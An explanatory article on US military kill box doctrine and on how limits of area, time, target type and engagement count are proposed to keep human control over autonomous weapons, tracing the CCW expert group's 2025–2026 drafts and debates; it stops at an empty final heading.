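# The military kill box and limits on where autonomous weapons may attack

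## What a kill box is in US military doctrine

A kill box is a block of ground and the airspace above it, with fixed edges, in which US and allied forces may fire on surface targets for a set period with less prior coordination than usual. Commanders set one up so that aircraft, artillery and ships from different services can attack the same ground quickly without hitting each other. Some proposals to restrain autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one, also use bounded, time-limited zones, but to restrict what people delegate to a machine rather than to reduce coordination between human shooters.

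Kill boxes address the problem of coordinating ground and air attacks. For example, an enemy column 50 kilometres ahead of an Army division might be within range of both the division's rockets and Air Force jets. If both attack without coordinating, a rocket may cross the path of a jet, or a jet may bomb a patrol that the division sent forward. Discussing every target first would reduce these risks but give the column time to drive away.

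US forces use fire support coordination measures, which are lines and areas on the map that mark where forces may fire freely, where they must ask first and where they may not fire. The 2019 edition of *JP 3-09*, the joint manual on fire support, divides them into permissive measures, which speed up attacks by removing a need to ask, and restrictive measures, which protect friendly forces by adding a need to ask.

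The fire support coordination line, which a land commander draws some way ahead of the troops, is the measure that matters most for the kill box. The air component has to coordinate with the land commander before striking short of the line, and the land component has to coordinate before firing beyond it, so a badly placed line seriously hinders attacks. An Army after-action report on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which StrategyPage (2024) reproduces, gives the usual distance as 30 to 40 kilometres, about as far as a division's own artillery can fire. In Iraq the line lay roughly 140 kilometres out, which left a "dead space" between the ground the division could influence and the ground the air component was attacking. A kill box is one way to open such a gap to air strikes, because under the 2019 edition, strikes short of the line need the land commander's approval in near real time unless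 a kill box or similar measure is in place.

The 2019 edition describes the kill box as a three-dimensional measure that normally joins a ground measure and an airspace measure. Inside it, forces may attack surface targets without further consulting the commander who set it up. They also don't need terminal attack control, the procedure in which a controller clears each aircraft to release its weapons. The box also keeps other aircraft and ground units out.

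### One box from start to finish

Much of the public detail on kill box procedure comes from *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Employment* (2005), by the Air Land Sea Application Center, which writes shared procedures for the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force. The version cited here is the draft the center circulated for signature in May 2005, a month before the final manual.

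Under the draft, the joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services in an operation, normally delegates the power to set up kill boxes to the commanders of the land, air, maritime and special operations components. A component commander who decides that a box is needed consults the other commanders it affects and sets its boundaries. These usually follow a standard map grid, but they can also follow terrain features or use coordinates or a radius around a point. Either the order that establishes the box or the special instructions to aircrews give its minimum and maximum altitudes. Staff can plan a box in advance, set up an "immediate" one during the fighting, or prepare an "on order" one to be activated by a triggering event.

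The draft gives the example of a box requested for grid cell 1B from 0200 to 1700 Greenwich time. Once established, the box is open by default, so crews need no further clearance to fire into it. It is "active" while aircraft are flying in it or weapons are taking effect there, and "cold" otherwise. From 1030 to 1100 the headquarters closes one numbered subdivision, and nobody may fire into that part without asking, while the rest stays open. At 1700 the headquarters cancels the box and the ordinary rules apply again.

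Establishing a kill box marks where a commander wants effects, but someone still has to task aircraft to go there. The draft compares this step to establishing a target. The first airborne controller, mission commander or flight lead to arrive takes charge of keeping the aircraft apart. Setting up the box automatically grants authority to engage, so a pilot with a mission there can search for targets and attack them without calling the establishing commander. The pilot must still follow that commander's target priorities, desired effects and timing. Aircraft without a mission in an active box must stay out unless the box's controlling authority lets them through.

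### Blue boxes, purple boxes and no-fire areas

In a blue kill box, aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination. Artillery shells and rockets may not land in or pass through the box unless the land or maritime commander has first coordinated with the air component. The 2005 draft does not restrict direct fire from the surface, such as a tank shooting at something its crew can see.

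A purple kill box adds surface-to-surface indirect fire from guns and rockets. The shells must then be kept away from the aircraft, and the draft lists separation by altitude, time or lateral distance. The U.S. Army's *Fire Support* (2011) typically uses altitude. The order sets a floor and a ceiling for the aircraft, and shells travel below the floor or above the ceiling. A purple kill box allows the use of more weapons, but it requires more planning and gives pilots less room.

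Friendly ground troops should not be in either kind of kill box. If a special operations team or a long-range patrol has to be there, the 2005 draft says the commander can either close the box or draw a no-fire area around the team. Restrictive measures always take priority inside a kill box, so fire can be restricted in parts of an open box. However, in both the 2011 Army manual and the 2019 joint edition, the headquarters that drew a no-fire area can approve fire into it mission by mission, and a unit under attack from an enemy inside it may reply with the minimum force it needs to defend itself.

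No-fire areas can protect civilians as well as soldiers. Under the 2019 edition, staff must review the no-strike list, a register of protected places and objects, and include suitable measures based on it in every fire plan. According to the manual, skipping this step may result in dead or injured civilians.

### How large a box is

The standard sizes come from a grid of latitude and longitude. One minute of latitude, a sixtieth of a degree, is about one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres), so a cell 30 minutes tall measures 30 nautical miles from north to south anywhere on Earth. Its width shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, because the meridians draw together towards the poles. At 30° north, about the latitude of southern Iraq:

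- width: 30 × cos 30° ≈ 26 nautical miles
- area: 30 × 26 ≈ 780 square nautical miles, or about 2,700 square kilometres

That is slightly larger than Luxembourg, but commanders can choose a much smaller area. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Employment* (2009), the edition that followed the 2005 manual, divides each cell into four quadrants of 15 by 15 minutes and each quadrant into nine "keypads" of 5 by 5 minutes. A keypad is one thirty-sixth of a cell, or about 22 square nautical miles at the same latitude.

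The 2009 edition gives the size of a cell as roughly 44 by 44 kilometres, but a cell measures 30 nautical miles, or about 55.6 kilometres, from north to south. Its width is 44 kilometres only near 38° north. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), an official account of the doctrine's history, describes the boxes of the 1991 Gulf War as "30 degree by 30 degree" grids. The unit should be minutes, because the paper gives the length as 30 nautical miles, and 30 degrees would be 1,800.

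### From the Gulf War grid to the 2022 manual

Fillman and DeFore report in *Kill Box Update 2022* (2022) that planners in South Korea and West Germany drew up a grid in the late 1970s to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, helicopters and artillery, and called its squares kill boxes. In the 1991 Gulf War, the air component used boxes measuring 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude to hunt Iraqi ground forces beyond the fire support coordination line. Air Force "killer scouts" found targets and kept the aircraft in each box apart. Neuenswander and colleagues explain that the boxes at that stage served mainly to manage airspace.

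Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US air headquarters for the region labelled every square of the theatre's grid a kill box and divided each into nine keypads. Each keypad measured 10 by 10 nautical miles, larger than the later five-minute kind. In an "open" box, aircraft could attack and the land component kept its artillery fire below an agreed altitude. A box that was not open could be used for any purpose. The term came to mean little more than a map reference, and a controller might send an aircraft to a "kill box" to refuel.

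Participants in the reviews after the invasion tried to undo this. They wanted a separate reference grid, and they didn't want aircraft sent to a kill box "unless they are supposed to kill something". Some thought the name was too barbaric, but the working groups kept it. The June 2005 manual made the kill box a fire support coordination measure for the first time, separated it from the reference grid, and introduced the blue and purple types.

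In February 2005 the Pentagon's test office began a joint test of kill box procedures, which led the test team to propose an alternative called the "Joint Fires Area". The team's draft kept about 85 per cent of the information in the 2005 manual and went into more detail on coordinators' duties, but it dropped the colours and described each area by the intended effects and the airspace needed to keep aircraft and shells apart. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2006), an earlier edition of *JP 3-09*, notes that the new term might replace "kill box" after testing. However, the full procedure depended on software that would not be ready until 2009, and the experts who met in May 2008 declined to base a manual on an untested tool. They adopted the proposal's best practices but kept the old name and colours. US forces in Korea used a version of the Joint Fires Area instead.

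Software later caused a worse problem. According to Fillman and DeFore, the Pentagon's information agency wrote a new message code for kill boxes in 2005, but the code never reached the system that produces the airspace control order, which tells forces who may use which airspace and when. The 2014 and 2018 editions of the manual therefore contained instructions that units could not carry out on their digital systems. Units in the field improvised, and nobody on the doctrine side noticed the problem until 2020. A test in 2021 showed that a kill box could be transmitted in the old format, although staff still had to track by hand whether each box was open or closed. Fillman and DeFore argue that a kill box should appear on the airspace control order because some forces may not otherwise know that it exists.

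The current edition is the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (October 2022). Its distribution is restricted, so the procedures described above come from older texts and may differ in detail from current practice.

### What a shooter may hit inside one

Despite its name, a kill box does not make everything inside it a lawful target. It changes whom the pilot has to ask before attacking, but the pilot must still check the target. The 2019 edition of *JP 3-09* calls for fire in a kill box to comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use weapons), and adds that designating one "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". The 2005 draft specifies that aircrew must still positively identify the target and observe the limits on collateral damage.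 The 2006 joint edition has no such warning in its kill box entry, but elsewhere it sets out the legal rule against excessive civilian harm as a rule for all attacks.

The manuals set out the rules but don't record how carefully crews followed them. Planners can also request changes to the rules of engagement, though not to the law of armed conflict. Under the 2005 draft, they consider whether the current rules of engagement "unduly" restrict attacks in kill boxes and, if so, ask for a change.

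People also confuse the kill box with three other kinds of zone. The most similar is the free-fire area, into which any weapon may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up, and where aircraft may drop munitions they need to get rid of. A free-fire area has no built-in airspace block to keep aircraft and shells apart. The 2019 edition gives the same warning about indiscriminate fire for free-fire areas. The kill zone of an ambush is the stretch of ground on which the ambushing unit concentrates its fire. An exclusion zone, such as the one Britain declared around the Falkland Islands in 1982, is a public warning, usually at sea, for ships and aircraft to keep out, whereas notices about a kill box go to friendly forces.

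All of this doctrine assumes a human crew, even for the MQ-9 drone, whose remote crews can use kill boxes for air interdiction, as Fillman and DeFore note. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention; the UN talks in Geneva use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system". Whatever the weapon, three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, govern the attack. Distinction requires attackers to direct their fire only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians, who lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry it out to do what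 is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be unlawful. A pilot in a kill box can apply these rules while looking at the target, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to apply them before knowing exactly what it will strike. Proposals for "meaningful human control" start from that difficulty.

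## How limits on area, time and target are meant to keep humans in control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. Its *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Richard Moyes, starts from the claims that most people would not accept a machine that applies force with no human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control either. The paper leaves open how much more a person has to do to be in control.

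One answer is to let the weapon find its own targets but restrict where it may attack, for how long, what kinds of target it may strike and how many engagements it may carry out. (An engagement is one application of force against one target.) The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A commander must judge the likely effects of an attack before launching it.
2. With an autonomous weapon, that judgment has to cover whatever the weapon may meet.
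3. Tight limits on area, duration, target type and number of engagements make this predictable.
4. So an attack within tight enough limits is still a human decision.

This is a reconstruction. The writers discussed below each accept some of these steps and qualify or reject others.

### The case for limits

The duty to judge effects in advance is the least disputed part. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the advocacy group Article 36 reads this as meaning humans. On this view, a machine that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is carrying out a process, not applying the law, and the commander has to anticipate the results.

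Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, oppose a ban on autonomous weapons but agree that proportionality depends on the civilian harm expected before an attack. In their example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen. The attack does not break the proportionality rule as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. A weapon whose effects nobody can forecast is therefore a legal problem even when it harms no civilians.

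How much the user of an autonomous weapon has to forecast depends on when the attack begins. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats an attack as starting when someone activates the weapon. From then on, the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits its target profile, the pattern of sensor data it treats as a target, even if it has not detected the object yet. On this view, the user has to consider everything the weapon might find. Some lawyers would start the attack later, when the weapon detects or selects a target, but by then there may be no person making a decision.

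Limits reduce how much a commander has to consider. Article 36 argues that, in any given environment, a larger area and a longer operating time make a weapon less predictable and so reduce human control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's aims may change after launch. The comparison holds only between equally complex environments, since a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small patch of land. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) adds that these problems are worse when the weapon is less predictable, reliable or transparent.

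Schmitt and Thurnher reach similar limits from the other side of the debate. They think even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers at all can be lawful where there are no civilians, as long as its range, endurance or programming keeps it there. They write that it "arguably" needs a time limit too, because few places stay free of civilians.

Restricting target types helps most when the targets are military by nature. Boulanin and colleagues give the examples of warships and incoming missiles, which a user can often assume will still be lawful targets when the weapon finds them. A bridge may be a lawful target only while the enemy is using it, so the user would also need to control the surroundings in real time. Air defences already rely on narrow target types. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count at least 30 countries with supervised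 systems that can shoot down missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. These systems can still hit the wrong target, as when the US Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 during the Iraq war.

Horowitz and Scharre give limits a smaller role. They ask for an informed and conscious decision, enough information about the target, weapon and context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. They include limits on area and time only among the design features that help keep a weapon controllable. On this account, a small box is useful mainly because it reduces what the commander has to find out.

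*Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017), a briefing for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, gives a different reason for limits in space and time. Brehm wants them to let people notice changing circumstances soon enough to adjust the operation. Brehm also calls for active human control over each attack, either continuous or at frequent intervals. Under this standard, even a commander who has set the limits well could not launch the weapon and turn to something else, as the four-step argument would allow.

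### A worked example

A rough formula shows what each limit does. Suppose a weapon hunts military vehicles and sometimes mistakes a civilian vehicle for one. Call the civilian vehicles it could confuse with a target "look-alikes". The expected number of wrongful engagements is then roughly:

f × (ρA + λT)

Here f is the misidentification rate, the share of look-alikes that the weapon wrongly attacks. The density of look-alikes at the start is ρ, so an area A already contains ρA of them. More drive in at a rate λ, which adds λT over the duration T.

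The numbers in this table are invented, and f is 0.02 throughout. The first area is about the size of one keypad in the US kill box grid, and the second is about the size of a full cell.

| Setting | ρ (per km²) | A (km²) | λ (per hour) | T (hours) | Expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad in open country | 0.2 | 75 | 3 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Full cell in open country | 0.2 | 2,700 | 18 | 2 | 11.5 |
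| Small part of a town | 200 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Empty sea | 0 | 2,700 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In two hours in the keypad, the weapon meets 15 look-alikes that were there at the start and 6 that arrive, and it wrongly attacks 2 per cent of them, or 0.42 on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about one in three. The full cell has 36 times the keypad's area but only six times its arrival rate, because its edge is six times as long. Leaving the weapon in the keypad for 24 hours would raise the average number of wrongful attacks to 1.74, so a small area doesn't make up for a long time limit.

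The formula assumes that look-alikes are equally common across the area, that the weapon examines each one once and that it has enough ammunition. It also assumes that f is known and constant, which is probably the least realistic assumption. A rate measured on a test range may not hold in dust or against an enemy trying to fool the sensors. Errors may also cluster. A weapon that mistakes one model of water truck for a rocket launcher will probably do so every time, so an average of 0.42 could mean no errors on most days and a dozen on a bad one. The formula also leaves out bystanders who die when the weapon hits a real target.

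A cap on engagements works differently from the other limits. It stops the weapon sooner but does not make it any better at telling a tank from a truck. Suppose the full cell also contains four enemy tanks and the weapon attacks them all. Without a cap, it makes about 15.5 attacks, and about three-quarters of these are wrong. With a cap of two, if it meets the vehicles in random order, it makes about 1.5 wrongful attacks. That is far less harm, but about three-quarters of the attacks are still wrong, and the weapon may use up both before it finds a tank.

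### Where and when, but not whom

Comparisons between bounded autonomous attacks and kill boxes seem to be rare in this literature. Neither Schmitt and Thurnher nor Roff and Moyes mention kill boxes. Brehm comes closest, with a section on "automated kill zones", but it concerns autonomous sentries.

The comparison also fails in the most important respect, because a pilot must check each target in a kill box, but nobody has to check each target inside the limits set for an autonomous weapon. Civilians who enter the area depend for their safety on the weapon's sensors and on how well the commander chose the limits.

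Humans do not always identify targets better than sensors do. Schmitt and Thurnher cite a 1994 case in northern Iraq, in which US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters after a close visual pass. In some conditions f may well be lower for a good sensor than for a pilot. But a pilot can respond to something nobody planned for, or hold fire when the law would allow an attack. Boulanin and colleagues argue that programming a weapon to recognise a white flag would not replace this flexibility.

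Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that commanders can build more of their judgment into the settings. Thurnher (2012), in *No One at the Controls*, suggests a preset limit on expected civilian casualties, which the weapon could exceed only with human approval. Schmitt and Thurnher think a threshold of one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity war. Ideally, the commander could adjust this threshold, and a more advanced weapon might automatically raise it for a tank heading towards the front. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues more broadly that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and ignore how states are developing and deploying these weapons.

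Boulanin and colleagues object that nobody can express the relationship between civilian harm and military advantage in numbers, because it depends on values and on the situation. An example from Schmitt and Thurnher partly supports this objection. Destroying a command post brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so a threshold can go out of date. They propose making thresholds either very conservative or adjustable. They also warn that the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon runs after a person last programmed it. Their defence of autonomous weapons therefore depends on a time limit more than their wording suggests.

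People also disagree about whether someone must be able to stop the weapon. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, called for commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reject both demands because they would rule out weapons as old as the sling, whose stones can't be recalled after release. Their argument is good for weapons that land within seconds at a place the user chose, but weaker for a weapon that searches for hours, because things that resemble its target can keep entering the area. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone can ensure lawful use in most combat. They would add controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out, and human supervision in all but the most static and predictable situations.

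Some critics think no limits on area, time or target would be enough. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay by Amoroso and Tamburrini for the European Society of International Law, argues from human dignity that only people should make decisions affecting the life, physical integrity and property of those caught up in a war. Otherwise, it argues, the people under attack have no chance to appeal to the attacker's shared humanity. This objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, so better prediction doesn't answer it. Article 36's *Targeting People* (2019) more narrowly calls for a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people, while warning that such a ban would not deal with every concern.

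### How much one "attack" can cover

The four-step argument relies on a human decision about each attack, so the maximum size of an attack matters. If a week-long hunt across a province counts as one attack, one decision at the start could be enough. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but sets no maximum size.

Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but argues that the attack must have some spatial, temporal or conceptual boundary. Otherwise, a commander could approve a large operation because its overall results looked acceptable, even though some of its strikes were unlawful. The organisation mainly worries that autonomous weapons will encourage armed forces to stretch the term "attack" to cover such operations. Asking armed forces to comply with existing law would then achieve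 less and less, because their use of the weapons would be changing how the law was understood.

Roff and Moyes want a person to make the legal judgment for each attack, rather than for a whole operation or strategy. Under their rule, a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But they concede that the law doesn't settle how long an attack may last or how close together its targets must be. The rule is therefore hard to apply until states agree where one attack ends and the next begins.

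Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I sets a partial limit by prohibiting bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as a single one when they are in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. A commander may not, for example, draw a box around a town that contains a barracks, a fuel depot and a radar station and then bombard the whole box as one target.

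This rule applies only to populated areas, so it doesn't restrict the size of a box in the desert. It is also unclear whether the rule covers an autonomous weapon that finds the barracks, depot and radar station and strikes each one separately, because the weapon would aim at three distinct objectives but the commander would have made only one decision about them. A lawyer who looks at where each strike lands might see no violation, but one who looks at the commander's decision might see what the rule forbids. Article 36 is closer to the second view, since it reads the Protocol as requiring human judgment about each specific military objective in the circumstances at the time.

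### An empty sea, a tank column and a town

The argument for limits is strongest for an empty stretch of sea. Schmitt and Thurnher use the example of warships on the high seas, far from navigation routes. With no look-alikes present, even a weapon that often mistakes look-alikes for targets would make no wrongful attacks, and the area could be large. The commander must still judge correctly that the sea is empty and will stay that way. A time limit reduces the chance that a fishing boat will enter the area.

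A tank column in a remote desert, another of their examples, is a little harder. Tanks are military by nature and few civilian vehicles resemble them, but the column moves. At 30 kilometres an hour it would cross a keypad from south to north in less than 20 minutes. To contain the column for two hours, the box would have to be about 60 kilometres long, and it might then include a road with civilian traffic. The limits that make the weapon predictable can also make it miss its target, so commanders will have a reason to loosen them. Even with no civilians nearby, a tank's crew may surrender after the commander launches the weapon, and limiting the attack to a box would not protect them.

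In a town, shrinking the box helps much less. The single square kilometre of town in the table produces about 14 times as many expected errors as the keypad, although the keypad is 75 times larger. To bring the town's figure down to 0.42, the weapon would have to misidentify about 0.14 per cent of look-alikes instead of 2 per cent. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not distinguish civilians from combatants. Boulanin and colleagues think that when targets are among civilians and the situation can change quickly, a user cannot foresee the effects from planning assumptions alone, and someone would have to supervise the weapon for as long as it operates.

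## How the limits are written into UN texts and US policy

States discuss rules for autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) meets in Geneva and works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker.

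### From the 2023 report to the December 2025 draft

In its 2023 report, the GGE said states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The word "should" made this a recommendation, and "when necessary" left each state to decide whether it needed any limits.

The group then worked on a "rolling text", which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. The version of 18 December 2025 is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Under paragraph 7B of its section III, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Scale covers all four operational limits: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number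 of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously.

The limits in that sentence are meant to make a weapon's effects foreseeable and controllable, much as in the argument from predictability. A state that could foresee and control those effects in some other way might claim to satisfy 7B without confining the weapon to a small area. The draft's strongest language is its prohibition on using a weapon whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

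Under paragraph 7C of the draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, so it could not redraw its own kill box. Paragraph 7E, the nearest thing in the draft to a kill box, would confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to "military objects", but it does not specify the perimeter's size.

### Paragraph 36 and the last week of talks

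Paragraph 36 of the draft report that in den Bosch circulated on 7 July 2026 set out four measures on human control, (a) to (d). In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the measures and urged states to keep them at their existing level of detail, but objected that the restriction on targets had disappeared.

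The group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations (2026) published machine-made transcripts, which are not official records, and they show that the wording was still changing. In den Bosch had offered new language that placed the measures in paragraph 38, changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", and left out the number of engagements. Some measures now described what a user "can" do, and the ICRC's delegate pointed out that this wording requires users to be able to limit a weapon but not to limit it.

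Israel welcomed the new word order because the old phrase, read as a single concept, might suggest continuous human control while the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted the reference to the number of engagements restored to the text. The ICRC rejected the idea that this reference merely repeats "scale", which seems right because a weapon with plenty of ammunition could make many attacks in a small box within an hour.

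On 3 September in den Bosch circulated another revision, which set out the measures in paragraph 37. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that paragraph's language was essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it workable. He had also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transfers because some states would not accept "shall" in it and he thought "should" would weaken existing obligations. Delegates discussed the paragraphs on human control in an informal session that night.

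The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. When in den Bosch presented it to the committee preparing the November Review Conference, he said it included a requirement of control and human judgment, an explanation of how people exercise them, and "relevant measures". The final paragraph may differ from the drafts in which of the four limits it names and in whether it uses "must" or "should" for them. In a statement a few hours before adoption, recorded in another United Nations transcript, Turkey placed the measure on mission parameters at paragraph 36(d). Turkey also listed several paragraphs that use "must". Paragraph 36 was not among them, but Turkey said the list was incomplete.

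The report creates no legal duty to set a limit, whichever verb it uses. It is a set of agreed elements for a possible instrument, and France reminded delegates during the final week that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. A "must" in the report has legal force only where it restates a rule that already binds the state concerned. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) carried the headline that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them.

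The definition affects which weapons any limits would cover. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari, quotes paragraph 25 of the adopted report, which describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Before adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that a weapon is still a lethal autonomous weapon system if people specify only a class of targets and the machine picks objects within it. He distinguished such a class from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers themselves have identified. A weapon set to attack any tank in a kill box therefore falls inside the definition, while one sent after a tank column that a commander has picked out may fall outside it.

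Sari also argues that in a network, it would be harder to say which system a limit on area or engagements applies to. One sensor might find a target, another check it and whichever launcher is free attack it, so the parts that make up the "system" may change from one engagement to the next.

### Who sets the numbers

The drafts set no maximum area or duration. The ICRC told delegates in September that the measures prescribe no specific thresholds. A commander, or a state through its own orders, would choose the limits.

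There is a good case for leaving the limits open, because a single maximum would be needlessly strict on an empty sea or far too loose in a town. Canada argued in the United Nations debate that measures should depend on context, and said it did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel held that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

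Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds, so nobody could intervene meaningfully "throughout the operation of the system", as one proposal would have required. This is a strong objection to constant supervision, but it hardly applies to limits, because an air defence battery can still have a fixed sector and a set period of operation.

Bangladesh disagreed, warning that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risk turning essential safeguards into options. Under a literal reading, a commander who lets a weapon attack anywhere in a province for a week has limited its area and duration. Anyone who thought the box too large would have to show that the commander could not have foreseen the effects, and the commander's own forces would hold most of the evidence. Austria feared "a myriad of national approaches" that would undermine the law.

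The ICRC responded that every measure should be compulsory, but that the details could vary from case to case. This addresses most of the argument for flexibility, since a duty to set a time limit doesn't dictate its length. A commander could still choose a bad limit, but would have to make a decision that investigators could later examine.

### Tanks and radars, but not people

The ICRC wants two restrictions on targets that would apply however small the box is. One would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. IHL also allows attacks on objects that become military objectives through their location, use or intended future use, but these objects can lose that status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian service before the weapon strikes. The weapon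 could then hit a civilian object even if it recognised the bus perfectly.

The ICRC traces this restriction to paragraph 7E of the December text and to an earlier draft from May 2025. But 7E uses the phrase "military objects", which is less precise and could be read to include a bus while it carries soldiers. By July the restriction was gone, and the ICRC proposed restoring it with the words "by nature". It repeated the request when it spoke in session in September.

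The other restriction would prohibit weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation where such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Using them in law enforcement would probably conflict with human rights law, which permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

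The ban turns on what the weapon looks for, so it would not protect a surrendering crew from a weapon that hunts tanks.

Opponents of both proposals mostly object to new rules in general. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory committee that IHL already applies in full to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. That may be true of some weapons, but better sensors don't fully solve the problem the ICRC raised about the bus, because the bus's legal status depends on how people are using it.

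The ICRC presents its restrictions as additions to existing law. Under them, armed forces could not send an autonomous weapon against a bridge that an enemy column was crossing, even where the attack would be lawful today, and they would get little use from one against fighters who travel in pick-up trucks. States still have to decide whether fewer mistakes are worth giving up those attacks. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, urges states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

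### What states want from Geneva

At the GGE's March 2026 session, the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" as the standard. The phrase fits how the law already assesses commanders, by what they could reasonably expect before an attack. But it omits control, so a commander could draw a very large box in good faith. In September the US delegate was broadly positive about the revised text. The United States thought the remaining work was to state existing law accurately and clearly mark anything that was not law.

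Turkey joined the consensus but read the text narrowly. It took every "must" as referring to obligations each state already has. This matters because Turkey, like the United States and Israel, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the source of much of the law on precautions. Turkey also said the text does not require constant direct human control, and that 36(d) allows autonomous functions within parameters a person has authorised. It opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. Russia also wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion, and it would leave the forms of human control to individual states.

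Many more states want to negotiate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how this support grew from the 42 countries that called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for a binding instrument at 98 states. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the adopted report for not fully reflecting the expert group's progress, but considered it a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

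The Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November 2026, had two proposed timetables for a draft protocol. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries had called for a draft in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

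The conference kept the 2028 date but dropped the commitment to a protocol. The GGE will keep developing an instrument until then, and the parties left it to the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also notes that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Because the group works by consensus, states that oppose a treaty can also block a recommendation for one.

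### The US rule on time and area

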